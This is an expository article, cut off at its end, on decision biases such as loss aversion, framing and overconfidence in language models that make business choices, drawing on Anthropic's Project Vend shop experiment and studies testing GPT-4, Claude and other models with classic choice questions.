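# Human decision biases in language models that make business choices

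## Decision biases and language models in business

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Firms now let language models decide how much stock to order, what price to offer and which risks to take. People make systematic errors in these decisions, which psychologists and economists have documented for half a century, and language models learn from what people write. A decision bias, in a person or a program, is a systematic departure of choices or beliefs from a stated standard, such as maximum expected profit.

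During 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. One model kept the shop and another acted as its chief executive. The models were versions of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's December report on the experiment, describes an employee asking the shop for a contract on a large amount of onions in January, at a price fixed in advance. The chief-executive model had bulk quotes of 50 to 80 cents a pound and proposed to lock in 65 cents, its "middle estimate", for 400 pounds. The employee would buy the onions elsewhere. The shop would pay the employee the difference if the January price was above 65 cents, and collect the difference if it was below. Both models were ready to go ahead when another employee pointed out that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law, bans such contracts.

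Legal questions aside, the deal is a gamble. At either end of the quoted range, the shop gains or loses 15 cents a pound on 400 pounds, or 60 dollars in total. Whether 65 cents was a good forecast is a separate question from whether a small shop should take the bet given a good forecast, and the two need different kinds of answers.

Models have since run larger businesses. According to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026), an agent (a model with tools that let it act) chooses the goods and sets the prices at Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique. A co-founder of Andon Labs, the company behind both shops, said of the vending business, "I don't actually think humans can do much better" (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, 2026), though he was judging his own product. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* reported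 in September 2026 that the boutique was losing money. A month later, PYMNTS's *AI Agents Get to Work in Retail* (2026) described retail agents moving from recommending products to managing inventory.

A bias is a pattern, such as orders that repeatedly miss in the same direction, and seeing it requires first defining what the right order would have been. The losses and the candles don't establish a bias, because new shops also lose money under human managers and anyone can over-order once.

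### Standards for choices and for beliefs

The simplest standard is expected value, the average payoff of an option with each outcome weighted by its probability. If the two ends of the onion range are equally likely, the contract has an expected value of 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 60 = 0 dollars. If the high price has a 60 per cent chance, it is 0.4 × 60 − 0.6 × 60 = −12 dollars. Someone who chooses by expected value alone is risk-neutral.

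Expected utility is a more general standard, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in 1944. It replaces each amount of money $x_i$ with its usefulness to the chooser, $u(x_i)$, before averaging over the probabilities $p_i$:

$$EV=\sum_i p_i\,x_i \qquad\qquad EU=\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the chooser's total wealth after the outcome. If each extra dollar is worth a little less than the one before, a loss of 60 hurts more than a gain of 60 helps, and the chooser declines the onion contract. A risk-averse chooser like this one is willing to give up some expected value for certainty, while a risk-seeking chooser gives it up for a chance at a larger payoff.

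Risk aversion is not in itself an error. The shop's original instructions, printed in an earlier *Project Vend* report from Anthropic (June 2025), were to generate profits, and they said the business would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. If the shop has 50 dollars, losing a fair bet of 60 dollars would bankrupt it, so refusing the bet is sensible. But when a large retailer places thousands of small, unrelated orders, its wins and losses mostly cancel out. A model that gives up expected profit for certainty on every order departs from the goal its owner set, and the lost profit adds up across orders.

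Risk aversion is also an error when it is inconsistent. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) gave 156 money managers two choices that depended on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. In the first, the managers could take a sure $25,000 or a bet that paid $25,000 if the change was below 30 points, nothing if it was between 30 and 35, and $75,000 if it was above 35. Sixty-eight per cent took the sure sum. The second choice was the same except that both options paid nothing if the change was below 30 points. This removed the same $25,000 from both options, so it gave no reason to switch, yet 77 per cent chose the riskier one. Just over half of the managers switched, which is inconsistent with any utility function, whether risk-averse or risk-seeking.

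Beliefs have their own standard, Bayes' rule, which fixes how far evidence $E$ should move the probability of a hypothesis $H$:

$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

Suppose one winter in ten brings an onion shortage, and a trade newsletter predicts a shortage before 80 per cent of the winters that have one and 20 per cent of the winters that don't. Over 100 winters, it would give 8 correct warnings and 18 false ones, so when it predicts a shortage, the probability of one is 8 in 26, or about 31 per cent. A buyer who answers "80 per cent" has not accounted for how rare shortages are.

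Each standard applies to a different kind of task. A belief task has a correct answer, such as a probability or a forecast. The answer to a preference task, such as how much risk to take, depends on what the chooser wants. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, built their tests of models from four companies around this division. Whether a model's 31 per cent is correct doesn't depend on what the business owner wants, but refusing the onion contract is right or wrong only relative to the owner's aims, which owners often leave unstated.

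### Prospect theory

Expected utility theory describes how a consistent chooser would act. The usual reference for how people actually act is prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky (1979) proposed in *Prospect Theory* after collecting choices that expected utility cannot explain. One pair of their questions shows the problem with little arithmetic.

People first imagine that they have received 1,000 on top of whatever they own. They then choose between a sure 500 more and an even chance of 1,000 more. Most take the sure 500. In a separate question the same people imagine that they have received 2,000, and choose between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000. Now most take the gamble. But the final outcomes are the same in both questions:

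| | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Given 1,000, then a gain | 1,500 | 1,000 or 2,000, equally likely |
| Given 2,000, then a loss | 1,500 | 2,000 or 1,000, equally likely |

Someone who likes certainty can take 1,500 both times, and someone who likes risk can gamble both times, but switching means the choice depended on how the options were described.

Prospect theory explains the switch by measuring outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, here the position just after the gift, instead of as total wealth. In the 1992 version Tversky and Kahneman gave a gain of $G$ dollars and a loss of $L$ dollars these values:

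$$v(G)=G^{\alpha}\qquad\qquad v(-L)=-\lambda L^{\beta}$$

Exponents below 1 make each further dollar count for less. The number $\lambda$ measures loss aversion, the extra weight that a loss gets over a gain of the same size. A second function turns each probability $p$ into a decision weight:

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

With $\gamma$ below 1, small probabilities weigh too much and large ones too little. For a bet with one possible gain and one possible loss, the total is the weighted value of the gain plus the weighted value of the loss. (Bets with more outcomes need a version that works on cumulative probabilities.)

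The researchers estimated these numbers by having 25 graduate students make long series of choices between gambles and sure amounts. The median estimates were 0.88 for both exponents, 2.25 for $\lambda$, and, for $\gamma$, 0.61 in gains and 0.69 in losses. The raw answers also show the probability weighting. The median student valued a 5 per cent chance of 100 dollars at 14 dollars, nearly three times its expected value, and a 95 per cent chance at only 78 dollars.

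The formula can be applied to the onion contract, treated as an even chance to win or lose 60 dollars. The gain has a value of $60^{0.88}$, about 36.7, and the loss has a value of −2.25 × 36.7, about −82.6. An even chance gets a weight of 0.421 for the gain and 0.454 for the loss. The total is roughly 15 − 37 = −22, so a chooser with the median student's parameters would refuse a bet that a risk-neutral chooser would be indifferent to. The Claude models accepted the contract, but this is weak evidence of risk neutrality because they were also agreeing with an enthusiastic colleague.

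The same formula reproduces the switch in the pair of questions. A sure gain of 500 has a value of 237, higher than the 184 for an even chance of gaining 1,000, so the sure gain is preferred. A sure loss of 500 has a value of −534, lower than the −446 for an even chance of losing 1,000, so the gamble is preferred.

The 1992 numbers deserve some caution because later work on language models uses them as the human benchmark. They come from 25 students at two Californian universities, who received a flat fee whatever they chose. They also fit some of the students' answers only loosely. When the students were asked how much they would need to win to accept an even bet that risked losing 100 dollars, their median answer was 202 dollars. The formula with the median parameters gives about 274. "People weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains" is a fair summary of the data, but the second decimal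 of 2.25 is not very reliable.

Three more biases come up often in business decisions:

- **Framing effect:** a change of choice caused by describing the same outcomes differently, as in the pair of questions above.
- **Anchoring:** staying too close to a number seen first. A buyer who hears an opening quote of 80 cents a pound may end up with too high an estimate of a fair price, even after learning that the quote was arbitrary.
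- **Overconfidence:** more certainty than the record supports. A forecaster who gives ranges meant to hold the true figure nine times in ten, and catches it six times, is overconfident.

### How a model learns, and how it can err

A language model is first trained to predict each next piece of text from the pieces before it, using an enormous collection of books, web pages and conversations. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the actual continuation becomes a little more probable. The collection includes textbooks that explain expected value, as well as many people's explanations of why they will not sell a losing share. A model that predicts both kinds of text well can produce either, and the wording of the request helps determine which it produces.

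The next stage of training uses human feedback. People compare answers and mark the better one, a second program learns to predict those marks, and further training shifts the model towards answers that would score well. This helps greatly to turn a text predictor into a usable assistant, but it also rewards whatever appeals to the raters, who are not judging profit. Anthropic suspects that many of its shop's troubles arose because training for helpfulness made the models decide more like a friend who wants to be nice than like a trader.

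Many recent models are then trained further on reasoning problems, largely from mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. The model writes out intermediate steps, and training reinforces the attempts that end in a correct answer. Models trained this way are called reasoning models, while conversational models are trained mainly to reply directly. Belief tasks closely resemble these checkable problems, so the extra training should help with them. Its effect on preference tasks is harder to predict, because there is no single correct answer to how much risk a shop should bear. The training might push a model towards computing expected value in every case, even when the owner would gladly pay to reduce risk.

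A model that has learned from people in these ways may repeat a human error, exaggerate it, or make an error that people do not. Bini and colleagues sorted answers into rational, human-like and neither, which distinguishes human errors from other errors but can miss exaggerated ones. If 70 out of 100 people choose the biased answer and a model chooses it every time, the model matches the human majority but is more biased than the group. Detecting this requires measuring the size of the bias in both the model and people.

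Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, measured decision biases in two open models that are small by 2026 standards. When choosing between gambles and sure amounts, Qwen-2.5-32B had a loss aversion of 1.54. A score of 1 means no loss aversion and the human benchmark is 2.25, so the model showed a weaker form of the human bias.

Gemma-7B seemed to exaggerate a human tendency in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Its estimated dislike of ending up with more than the other player was 0.54, roughly double the 0.2 to 0.3 typical of people. This dislike counts as a bias if the goal is to maximize profit. However, the estimate is based on how much the model offered, and a proposer might also offer a lot just to avoid a refusal.

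When the researchers told Qwen to play as a man named Joseph or a woman named Kelly, its loss aversion fell to 0.80, meaning it weighed losses less than gains. People usually do the opposite. The 0.80 figure is unreliable because the loss estimates for the two personas match to three decimals and are all suspiciously round, which may mean that the fitting procedure hit a preset limit.

A clearer example of an error unlike a human's comes from the office shop's first months, when Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it. A customer offered 100 dollars for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs 15 dollars online. According to Anthropic, the model replied that it would keep the request in mind for future inventory decisions. The model faced no prospect of a loss and no uncertainty about the odds, so neither loss aversion nor distorted probabilities can explain the missed sale.

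## How researchers test a language model for decision biases

Researchers test whether an error like the missed soft-drink sale is part of a pattern by giving a model the same controlled choice many times and comparing its answers with a standard. The simplest tests show only whether an error occurs, while tests that estimate its size require more assumptions.

### Classic questions in business settings

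One approach is to ask a model questions that people reliably get wrong. Chen, Kirshner and colleagues did this for 18 biases in *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar*, using the June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They wrote each question in its standard form and in two business forms, one about inventory or purchasing and one about other operations. They asked each form of the question 30 times, each time in a fresh conversation. They set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, to 1.

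A standard question describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination, and asks for a ranking of eight statements about her from most to least likely. The statements include that she is a bank teller, that she is active in the feminist movement, and that she is both. Being both cannot be more likely than being a bank teller, yet 85 per cent of the people Tversky and Kahneman tested in 1983 ranked it higher. The inventory version describes a clothing factory with a reputation for sustainability instead of Linda, and replaces the statement about being a bank teller with one about acid-washed denim. The researchers who tested language models sorted the rankings into violations of this rule, non-violations, and improper answers that left statements out.

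Chen and colleagues also needed to know how often a model would make the error by ranking at random. They put this rate at one in three and tested whether the models made the error more often. But the three linked statements can be ranked in six orders, and only two of them put the combined statement last. If any other order counts as an error, random ranking fails two times in three, and comparing the models with a rate of one in three makes it too easy to find bias.

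No single answer to a preference task is wrong, so researchers look for bias by comparing a model's answers to two questions. In one pair, the model chooses between a sure gain of 3,000 dollars and an 80 per cent chance of gaining 4,000, and then between a sure loss of 3,000 and an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000. The gamble averages 3,200 dollars, so a risk-neutral model gambles for the gain and accepts the sure loss. Most people do the reverse. Bini and colleagues sorted answers into rational, human-like and neither. Under that scheme, a model that takes the sure option both times would count as "neither", even though its choices are consistent and cautious, which may be what its owner wants.

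Moving a question into a business setting can also change its correct answer by accident. In a standard question, a disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test wrongly flags 5 per cent of healthy people. If the test catches every real case, someone who tests positive has about a 2 per cent chance of being ill. In the inventory version, 1 phone in 1,000 is defective, and when customers return phones, "5% of the time, the phone is not actually damaged". Read literally, this means 95 per cent of returned phones are defective. A researcher who scores both versions against 2 per cent would therefore record a correct answer of 95 per cent as a bias.

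### Price lists and the certainty equivalent

A price list measures how much a model likes or dislikes risk. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a gamble and a sure amount of tokens, a made-up unit of money. The gamble gave an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, and the sure amount ran from 5 to 15 tokens in steps of one. The researchers put each of the eleven choices to the model 50 times and recorded how often it took the sure amount. The certainty equivalent (CE) is the sure amount that the chooser finds exactly as good as the gamble, and it lies where that share crosses one half.

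Suppose a model gambles whenever the sure amount is 9 tokens or less and takes the sure amount from 10 upwards. Its CE lies between 9 and 10, so the estimate is the midpoint, 9.5. The gamble has an expected value of 10, so the risk premium is (9.5 − 10)/10, or −5 per cent. A negative premium normally indicates risk aversion, but a risk-neutral model could give the same answers, because it has no reason to prefer either option at exactly 10 tokens and may take the sure amount. If it gambled at 10 instead, the estimate would be 10.5 and the premium +5 per cent. The list's whole-token steps are too coarse to distinguish either result from neutrality, so Mikaelson and colleagues read a CE near 9.5 as neutral. The median student's parameters from 1992 give a CE of about 7.5 tokens, a premium of −25 per cent.

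Some models switch gradually, taking the sure amount in some runs and the gamble in others. The researchers therefore fit a smooth curve to the shares, where $x$ is the sure amount:

$$P(\text{sure}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1 x)}}\qquad\qquad CE=-\frac{\beta_0}{\beta_1}$$

The curve assumes that a model switches only once, but some models don't. The small model Qwen3-8B showed the largest shift in one experiment, more than four tokens, but the researchers discarded that result because the model did not take the sure amount more often as the amount rose. Refusals can also distort the results. Claude Opus 5.5 refused one question about its own autonomy on 89 per cent of calls when the gamble came first and on 1 per cent when the sure option came first.

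Premiums from different gambles are hard to compare because their possible ranges differ. For an even chance of 90 or 110 dollars, the lowest possible premium is −10 per cent, from a chooser who would accept a certain 90 dollars instead. In the 20-token gamble, the premium can be as low as −100 per cent. The researchers therefore measured where the certainty equivalent (CE) falls between the worst and best outcomes, with 0.5 as neutral.

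The instructions also affect what a test can show. In a separate test with dollars, Mikaelson and colleagues used a finer list of 41 sure amounts, but they also gave the gamble's expected value in the prompt. A model that then chooses by expected value is using a number it was given, and might not have calculated it otherwise.

### Fitting a curve to many choices

Researchers can't tell from a single CE why a chooser avoids a gamble. The median student's CE of 7.5 tokens comes from both the shrinking value of extra money, which alone would give 9.1, and the low weight the student gives to an even chance. A chooser who weighs probabilities correctly but has a value exponent of 0.70 would also have a CE of 7.5. To separate these causes, researchers vary the amounts and probabilities over many gambles, then look for the prospect-theory parameters that make the recorded choices most probable.

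Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, did this with three series of lotteries, one of them designed to measure loss aversion. Their formula turns the difference in value between the safer option $K$ and the riskier option $U$ into a predicted share of safe choices:

$$P(K)=\frac{e^{V(K)-V(U)}}{1+e^{V(K)-V(U)}}$$

This procedure returns parameters for any set of answers, including random ones, so the researchers checked how well the formula reproduced the choices. They required an average gap of at most 0.20 between predicted and actual shares. They also required a pseudo-R² of at least 0.10, which measures the improvement over guessing (0 means none, and 1 would be perfect prediction). Four of their seven models show why the check matters:

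| Model | Loss aversion | Average gap | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.909 | 0.257 | 0.067 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.010 | 0.047 | 0.116 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 4.000 | 0.115 | 0.206 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 1.499 | 0.134 | 0.225 |

Qwen2.5-14B's loss aversion of 1.909 looks the most human in the table, but the model fails both checks, so the estimate doesn't describe anything stable in its choices. An estimate can also be unreliable when the model passes. Qwen2.5-7B passes, but its 0.010 would mean that it gives losses almost no weight, and the researchers treat it as a value at the edge of the permitted range. GPT-5-Mini's round 4.000 looks like another such limit, like the suspicious estimates that Corazzini and colleagues obtained for their two personas. The prompts also forbade GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash from calculating expected values, so their parameters may not describe how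 they choose when they are allowed to.

A poor fit might mean only that prospect theory is the wrong formula. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, therefore fitted many kinds of utility function to the choices of six small open models and tested each function on choices left out of the fitting. The best function predicted 94 per cent of these choices for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but only 60 per cent for a reasoning model of the same size, where random guessing would get about half. All six models had scored "average" on a standard 13-question survey of financial risk tolerance, so the survey did not distinguish a model with a fairly predictable attitude to risk from one whose choices none of the functions predicted well.

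Fitting can also make a wrong belief look like a preference. A model that orders too little stock may be risk-averse, or it may underestimate demand. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask the model for its probabilities along with its choice, then estimate which costs would make that choice the best one given those probabilities.

### Pricing a marketing cue

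The wording of a product page can sway a shopping agent, and researchers can measure the effect in money. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, showed models two products with the same price, star rating, number of ratings and specifications. One description had an extra sentence, the cue, such as a claim that the product is a best-seller. The researchers then raised that product's price in steps, up to 26 per cent above its rival's. The cue's price-equivalent is the premium at which the model chooses the product with the cue half the time.

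They used six pairs of headphones and six pairs of coffee machines, with 24 runs for each pair at each price. The main data cover seven models and 113,472 trials. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, took the full set of cues, and its results for headphones included these:

| Cue | Chosen at equal price | Price-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Best-seller, over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% |
| Neutral factual sentence | about 100% | 2.0% |
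| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." | 72% | 22.3% |

When products cost the same, even a neutral sentence can determine which one the model chooses, because nothing else important separates them. The neutral sentence stops having an effect after a very small price increase, while the best-seller claim offsets an increase of about 17 dollars on a 130-dollar pair of headphones. A test at equal prices would also have ranked the scarcity claim above the "9 out of 10" claim, although the scarcity claim offsets a much smaller price increase.

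A high price-equivalent isn't always evidence of bias. A sensible buyer might pay more for a product because 10,000 people have bought it, since that is useful information. Expert endorsements had much effect only where they were relevant. "Recommended by audio experts" was worth 19.8 per cent on headphones and 1.9 per cent on a coffee machine. The 22.3 per cent result for "9 out of 10" is a framing effect, because the rival's description stated the same fact by saying that 1 in 10 buyers returns it. The same contrast had a price-equivalent of zero for Llama-3.3-70B.

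Comparisons between models are harder to interpret, because a price-equivalent also depends on how sensitive the model is to price. Amazon's Nova Micro chose products with the strongest cues even when they cost more than twice as much as the rival. But when the researchers offered it two identical products with no cue, one costing 10 per cent more, it chose the more expensive one 44 per cent of the time. Its large price-equivalents therefore mostly reflect low sensitivity to price.

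### Order, wording and memory

With all these methods, researchers can mistake a habit of answering, such as picking the first option, for a decision bias. GPT-4o chose whichever product came first in 56 per cent of Buecheler and colleagues' trials, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in about 97 per cent. Researchers usually correct for this by showing each option first in half the runs. But a model that always picks the first option then chooses each product half the time, which looks like indifference, so researchers also need to examine the two orders separately. For GPT-4o, the scarcity claim was worth 6.1 per cent in first position and 0.9 per cent in second.

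To check for sensitivity to wording, Mikaelson and colleagues reworded their token question in 37 ways without changing its meaning, for example by replacing "50%" with "5 in 10 times". In another 31 versions, they added a sentence that should make no difference, such as a note that a financial adviser would review the answer. They also varied the order of the options and whether the model saw the sure amounts together or one at a time. For Claude Opus 5, changing the order moved the CE by 0.95 tokens, and changing how the amounts were presented moved it by 1.46. Neither change affected GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. The paper's text describes Opus 5 as the most stable of the four, but its figures measure movement, so they show that Opus 5 was the least stable. A CE of 9 from one prompt is therefore weak evidence about Opus 5, because a different prompt could easily shift its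 answer by a token.

Repeated runs show how much a model's answers vary by chance. If 15 of 30 answers contain an error, the 95 per cent margin of error is about plus or minus 18 percentage points. More runs narrow that margin, but they don't make the questions more varied. Buecheler and colleagues' best-seller claim had an overall effect of 12.9 per cent, but the effect ranged from 10 to more than 26 per cent for individual pairs of headphones. Thousands of further trials on the same six pairs would not show the effect on a seventh.

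Fifty runs of one model are not equivalent to 50 people. To conclude that a model is more biased than people, researchers need human participants who answer the same questions under the same conditions. Wang, Lin and colleagues instead took their human parameters from a 2010 study, and Buecheler and colleagues compared their shopping agents with the general literature on persuasion. Their results can show that a model is biased, but they cannot reliably show whether it is more biased than a human shopper would be.

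Memorization is a harder problem. The Linda question has been in print since 1983, usually with the correct answer and a description of the common mistake. A model may reproduce the correct answer but still make the same error on other questions, or it may repeat the mistake because its training text describes it so often. Rewriting the question as a business decision helps, but a model may still answer from memorized text if the structure is similar. If the result does change, the cause may be a flaw in the new wording, as in the phone question.

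*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) reports 400 separate sessions with GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, using two invented currencies, the Tenit and the Tanas, to avoid familiar material. The researchers told the models that the currencies had equal value but that people tended to treat them differently. They swapped the names in half the sessions in case a model favoured one name. In one study, the evidence of human preference was that people chose 28 Tanas over 26 Tenits. This isn't evidence that people prefer the Tanas as a currency, because 28 Tanas are worth more than 26 Tenits. A model that favours the Tanas after reading it is copying what looks like a human preference, without a reason to prefer that currency.

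### Whether answers predict actions

Most of these tests use imaginary money, so they may not show what an agent will do with a firm's real stock and cash. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models how cautiously they intended to play a card game, then had them play it. In the game, turning over more cards can win more but risks a loss. Stated intentions had a correlation of 0.22 with play in the same conversation and 0.12 with play in a separate one, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. In people, intentions and behaviour usually correlate at about 0.47. The correlation for honesty was higher, at 0.53 even across conversations, so the weak result for risk doesn't apply to everything models report about themselves.

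These correlations compare runs of the same model under different settings, so they don't show whether a model that sounds cautious is more cautious than other models. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) examines that question across a broader range of behaviour. A model's answers about itself had a correlation of 0.24 with its behaviour. Other models' answers about themselves predicted its behaviour better, with a correlation of 0.35. Models' answers seem to describe how AI systems behave in general and to reveal little about how each model differs.

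Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They altered the internal activity of four small open models while the models answered questionnaires and played risk games. Changes based on descriptions of a risk-taking personality shifted the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 comparisons but never shifted how the models played. Changes based on the models' own past choices in the games shifted their play every time but had little effect on their questionnaire answers. In these models, at least, a questionnaire measures something largely separate from the behaviour that matters to a firm.

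A model's choices may predict more of its behaviour than its self-descriptions do, but the evidence is mixed. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, had five leading models choose between pairs of organizations. These preferences correlated almost perfectly with the models' later advice on donations (0.94 to 0.98). The researchers then told the models that correct answers on a reading test would earn money for a particular organization. Any gain in accuracy from working for a preferred organization was less than one percentage point. They found no effect on longer tasks that required tools, though they ran too few of these to rule out a small one. *Value Leakage* (2026), however, found that how long models persisted with an agentic task depended on who would receive the donation.

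A language model may not act on a correct belief. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that moved around simple grid worlds and found that they often had the relevant information but did not act on it reliably. An ordering agent could likewise pass a forecasting test and still order the wrong quantity.

A more direct test makes the model act on its choice. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models picked shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as alphabetizing, than when it was creative. The equivalent test for a stock-ordering agent is to run it on past sales data, with its usual tools and instructions, and record the orders it places.

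## Broad tests of many biases at once

Two projects that asked language models many short questions shaped the debate about the models' decision biases. Both concluded that as models improve, they reason more accurately but choose more like people. Developers have since replaced the models tested, which date from 2022 to 2024, so the scores are only of historical interest. It still matters to firms today whether the conclusion was well supported and whether it holds for newer models.

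### Eighteen biases in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Chen and colleagues posted a working paper in March 2023 and published the final version in 2025. They first ran each test in ten conversations with the January 2023 version of ChatGPT, then ran the larger experiment on the two June 2023 models. In *Managers versus ChatGPT*, Kirshner, one of the team, puts the total at nearly 8,000 responses. The models gave the typical human answer in almost half of the experiments.

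The models did best where a well-known formula gives the answer. One question asks how many ways a delivery truck can stop at exactly two, five or eight of ten distribution centres. The answers are 45, 252 and 45, since choosing eight centres to visit means choosing two to skip. Both models' median answers were correct, whereas people tend to guess that more stops allow fewer patterns. On the rare-disease question, GPT-4 gave the right answer of about 2 per cent every time, while only 11 of 60 people at Harvard Medical School did so.

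That perfect score includes the question about returned phones, where the literal answer is 95 per cent. GPT-4 again answered about 2 per cent, probably because the wording was so similar to the disease question that it applied the same formula. The researchers counted this as avoiding base-rate neglect, the habit of ignoring how rare something is, but a manager asking about returned phones would have received a badly wrong number.

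The models also seemed free of the sunk-cost fallacy, which is continuing a project because of the money already spent on it. In one item, a retailer has finished 90 per cent of the production run of a new dress when a competitor stocks shops with a nearly identical one, priced just above the retailer's unit cost. The model must say whether to spend the last 100,000 dollars of the budget on finishing and shipping the dresses. In the comparison question, the 100,000 dollars would pay for a dress that nobody has started making. Both models mostly advised against spending in both cases, so past spending didn't seem to sway them. But the money buys different things in the two cases. If the last tenth of the work costs a tenth of the total, finishing the dresses turns 100,000 dollars into stock that could sell for about a million. A model can therefore pass this test by rejecting every troubled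 project, which may be bad advice.

ChatGPT often made human-like errors on questions that have a correct answer but no obvious formula. One question describes a warehouse with four storage areas, labelled perishable, non-perishable, temperature-controlled and not temperature-controlled. The manager must decide which areas to inspect to check the rule that every area with perishable items is temperature-controlled. The right choices are the perishable area and the one without temperature control, because only perishable items stored without temperature control break the rule. Most people choose the perishable and temperature-controlled areas, and ChatGPT typically made the same mistake. GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 on this type of question in all three settings.

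GPT-4 was also worse than GPT-3.5 at imitating chance. When the researchers asked for 50 random coin tosses, the correlation between one toss and the next was −0.11 for GPT-3.5 and −0.34 for GPT-4. True randomness gives about zero. A correlation of −0.34 means GPT-4 switched between heads and tails about 67 per cent of the time. When asked to pick random sale days, it switched between sale and non-sale days about 70 per cent of the time, so an attentive customer could often have guessed whether tomorrow's price would be lower.

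INFORMS, which publishes the journal, summed up the study in *AI Thinks Like Us* (2025) by saying that AI is great at maths but struggles with judgement calls. The warehouse and coin-toss results don't fit this summary well, since neither question depends on anyone's preferences. They fit better with Kirshner's own account, in which the models use a formula when they can identify one and human-like shortcuts when they can't. On that account, whether a question concerns a belief or a preference matters less than whether the model has a method for answering it.

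On preferences, GPT-4 was the more cautious of the two. One item offers a choice between a smaller order that earns 5,500 or 4,500 dollars with equal chances and a larger one that earns 9,500 or 1,000. GPT-4 usually chose the smaller order, giving up 250 dollars of expected profit, as some owners would gladly do. Its answers about a film script are harder to defend. The script had a 2.08 per cent chance of earning 70,000 dollars, an expected value of 1,456 dollars. GPT-4 almost always declined to buy it for 2,000 dollars, but always declined to sell it for the same price when the company already owned it. These answers imply that the script was worth more once the company owned it, which economists call the endowment effect. The effect led GPT-4 to refuse an offer 544 dollars above the script's expected value.

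At least one result that the researchers labelled a bias was good judgement. In the question, a product needs parts from two suppliers, one late two-thirds of the time and the other one-sixth. A consultant could reduce the first supplier's risk of delay to one-half or the second's to zero. The researchers expected an unbiased chooser to value these changes equally, because each subtracts one-sixth from a supplier's probability of delay, but GPT-4 preferred to help the worse supplier. Production stops if either supplier is late, however. If the delays are independent, the chance that both deliver on time starts at 28 per cent. Helping the worse supplier raises it to 42 per cent, while eliminating the better one's delays raises it only to 33, so GPT-4 made the better choice. It showed the same preference in a question about repair technicians where the two improvements were equal, so the bias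 label fits that result.

Chen and colleagues concluded that answers were notably consistent between the standard and business settings. That conclusion is more convincing for calculations than for preferences. GPT-4 avoided unknown odds in the standard question about coloured balls but favoured them when choosing which fruit to import. Another standard question describes a disease expected to kill 600 people and offers a choice between saving 200 for certain and a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the options are described in terms of deaths instead of lives saved, the share of people choosing the certain option falls from 72 to 22 per cent. GPT-3.5 showed little sign of this framing effect in any setting, but its preference for the certain option varied widely between settings. It chose that option in 90 per cent of answers about the disease, 43 per cent about a factory strike and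 7 per cent about inventory.

### Preferences and beliefs in twelve models

Bini and colleagues compared more models with fewer questions. They took a leading model, a smaller one and an older one from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and asked each of them six preference questions and ten belief questions, 100 times each. Their draft of January 2026 still reports models from 2022 to 2024. For the four leading models, these are the numbers of questions on which most answers were human-like or rational:

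| Model | Human-like on preferences (of 6) | Rational on beliefs (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

The older Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to only one preference question, and Gemini 1.0 Pro was mostly right on only two belief questions. Across the four companies, newer models were 27 percentage points more likely than older ones to give a human-like answer about preferences and 41 points more likely to give a rational one about beliefs.

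The evidence about model size is weaker. Larger models gave fewer rational answers to preference questions, but the rise in human-like answers was not statistically significant. The OpenAI comparison is also doubtful because it uses GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4. OpenAI has not published the size of either model, and GPT-4o was newer and scored higher on a standard test of knowledge.

How preferences are scored also affects the result. In one pair of questions, people receive 1,000 dollars and then face a gain, or receive 2,000 dollars and then face a loss. The researchers counted taking the sure option both times as rational and gambling both times as "other", although both are consistent. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro took the sure gain and gambled on the loss in all 100 runs, so the wording influenced them. But the sure option and the gamble have the same expected value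 in each question, so a firm that cares only about average profit would lose nothing from this inconsistency, whereas it would lose money by refusing to sell the film script.

Two further tasks came closer to business decisions. The first tested forecasting with random series in which each value keeps a fraction $\rho$ of the previous one and adds noise:

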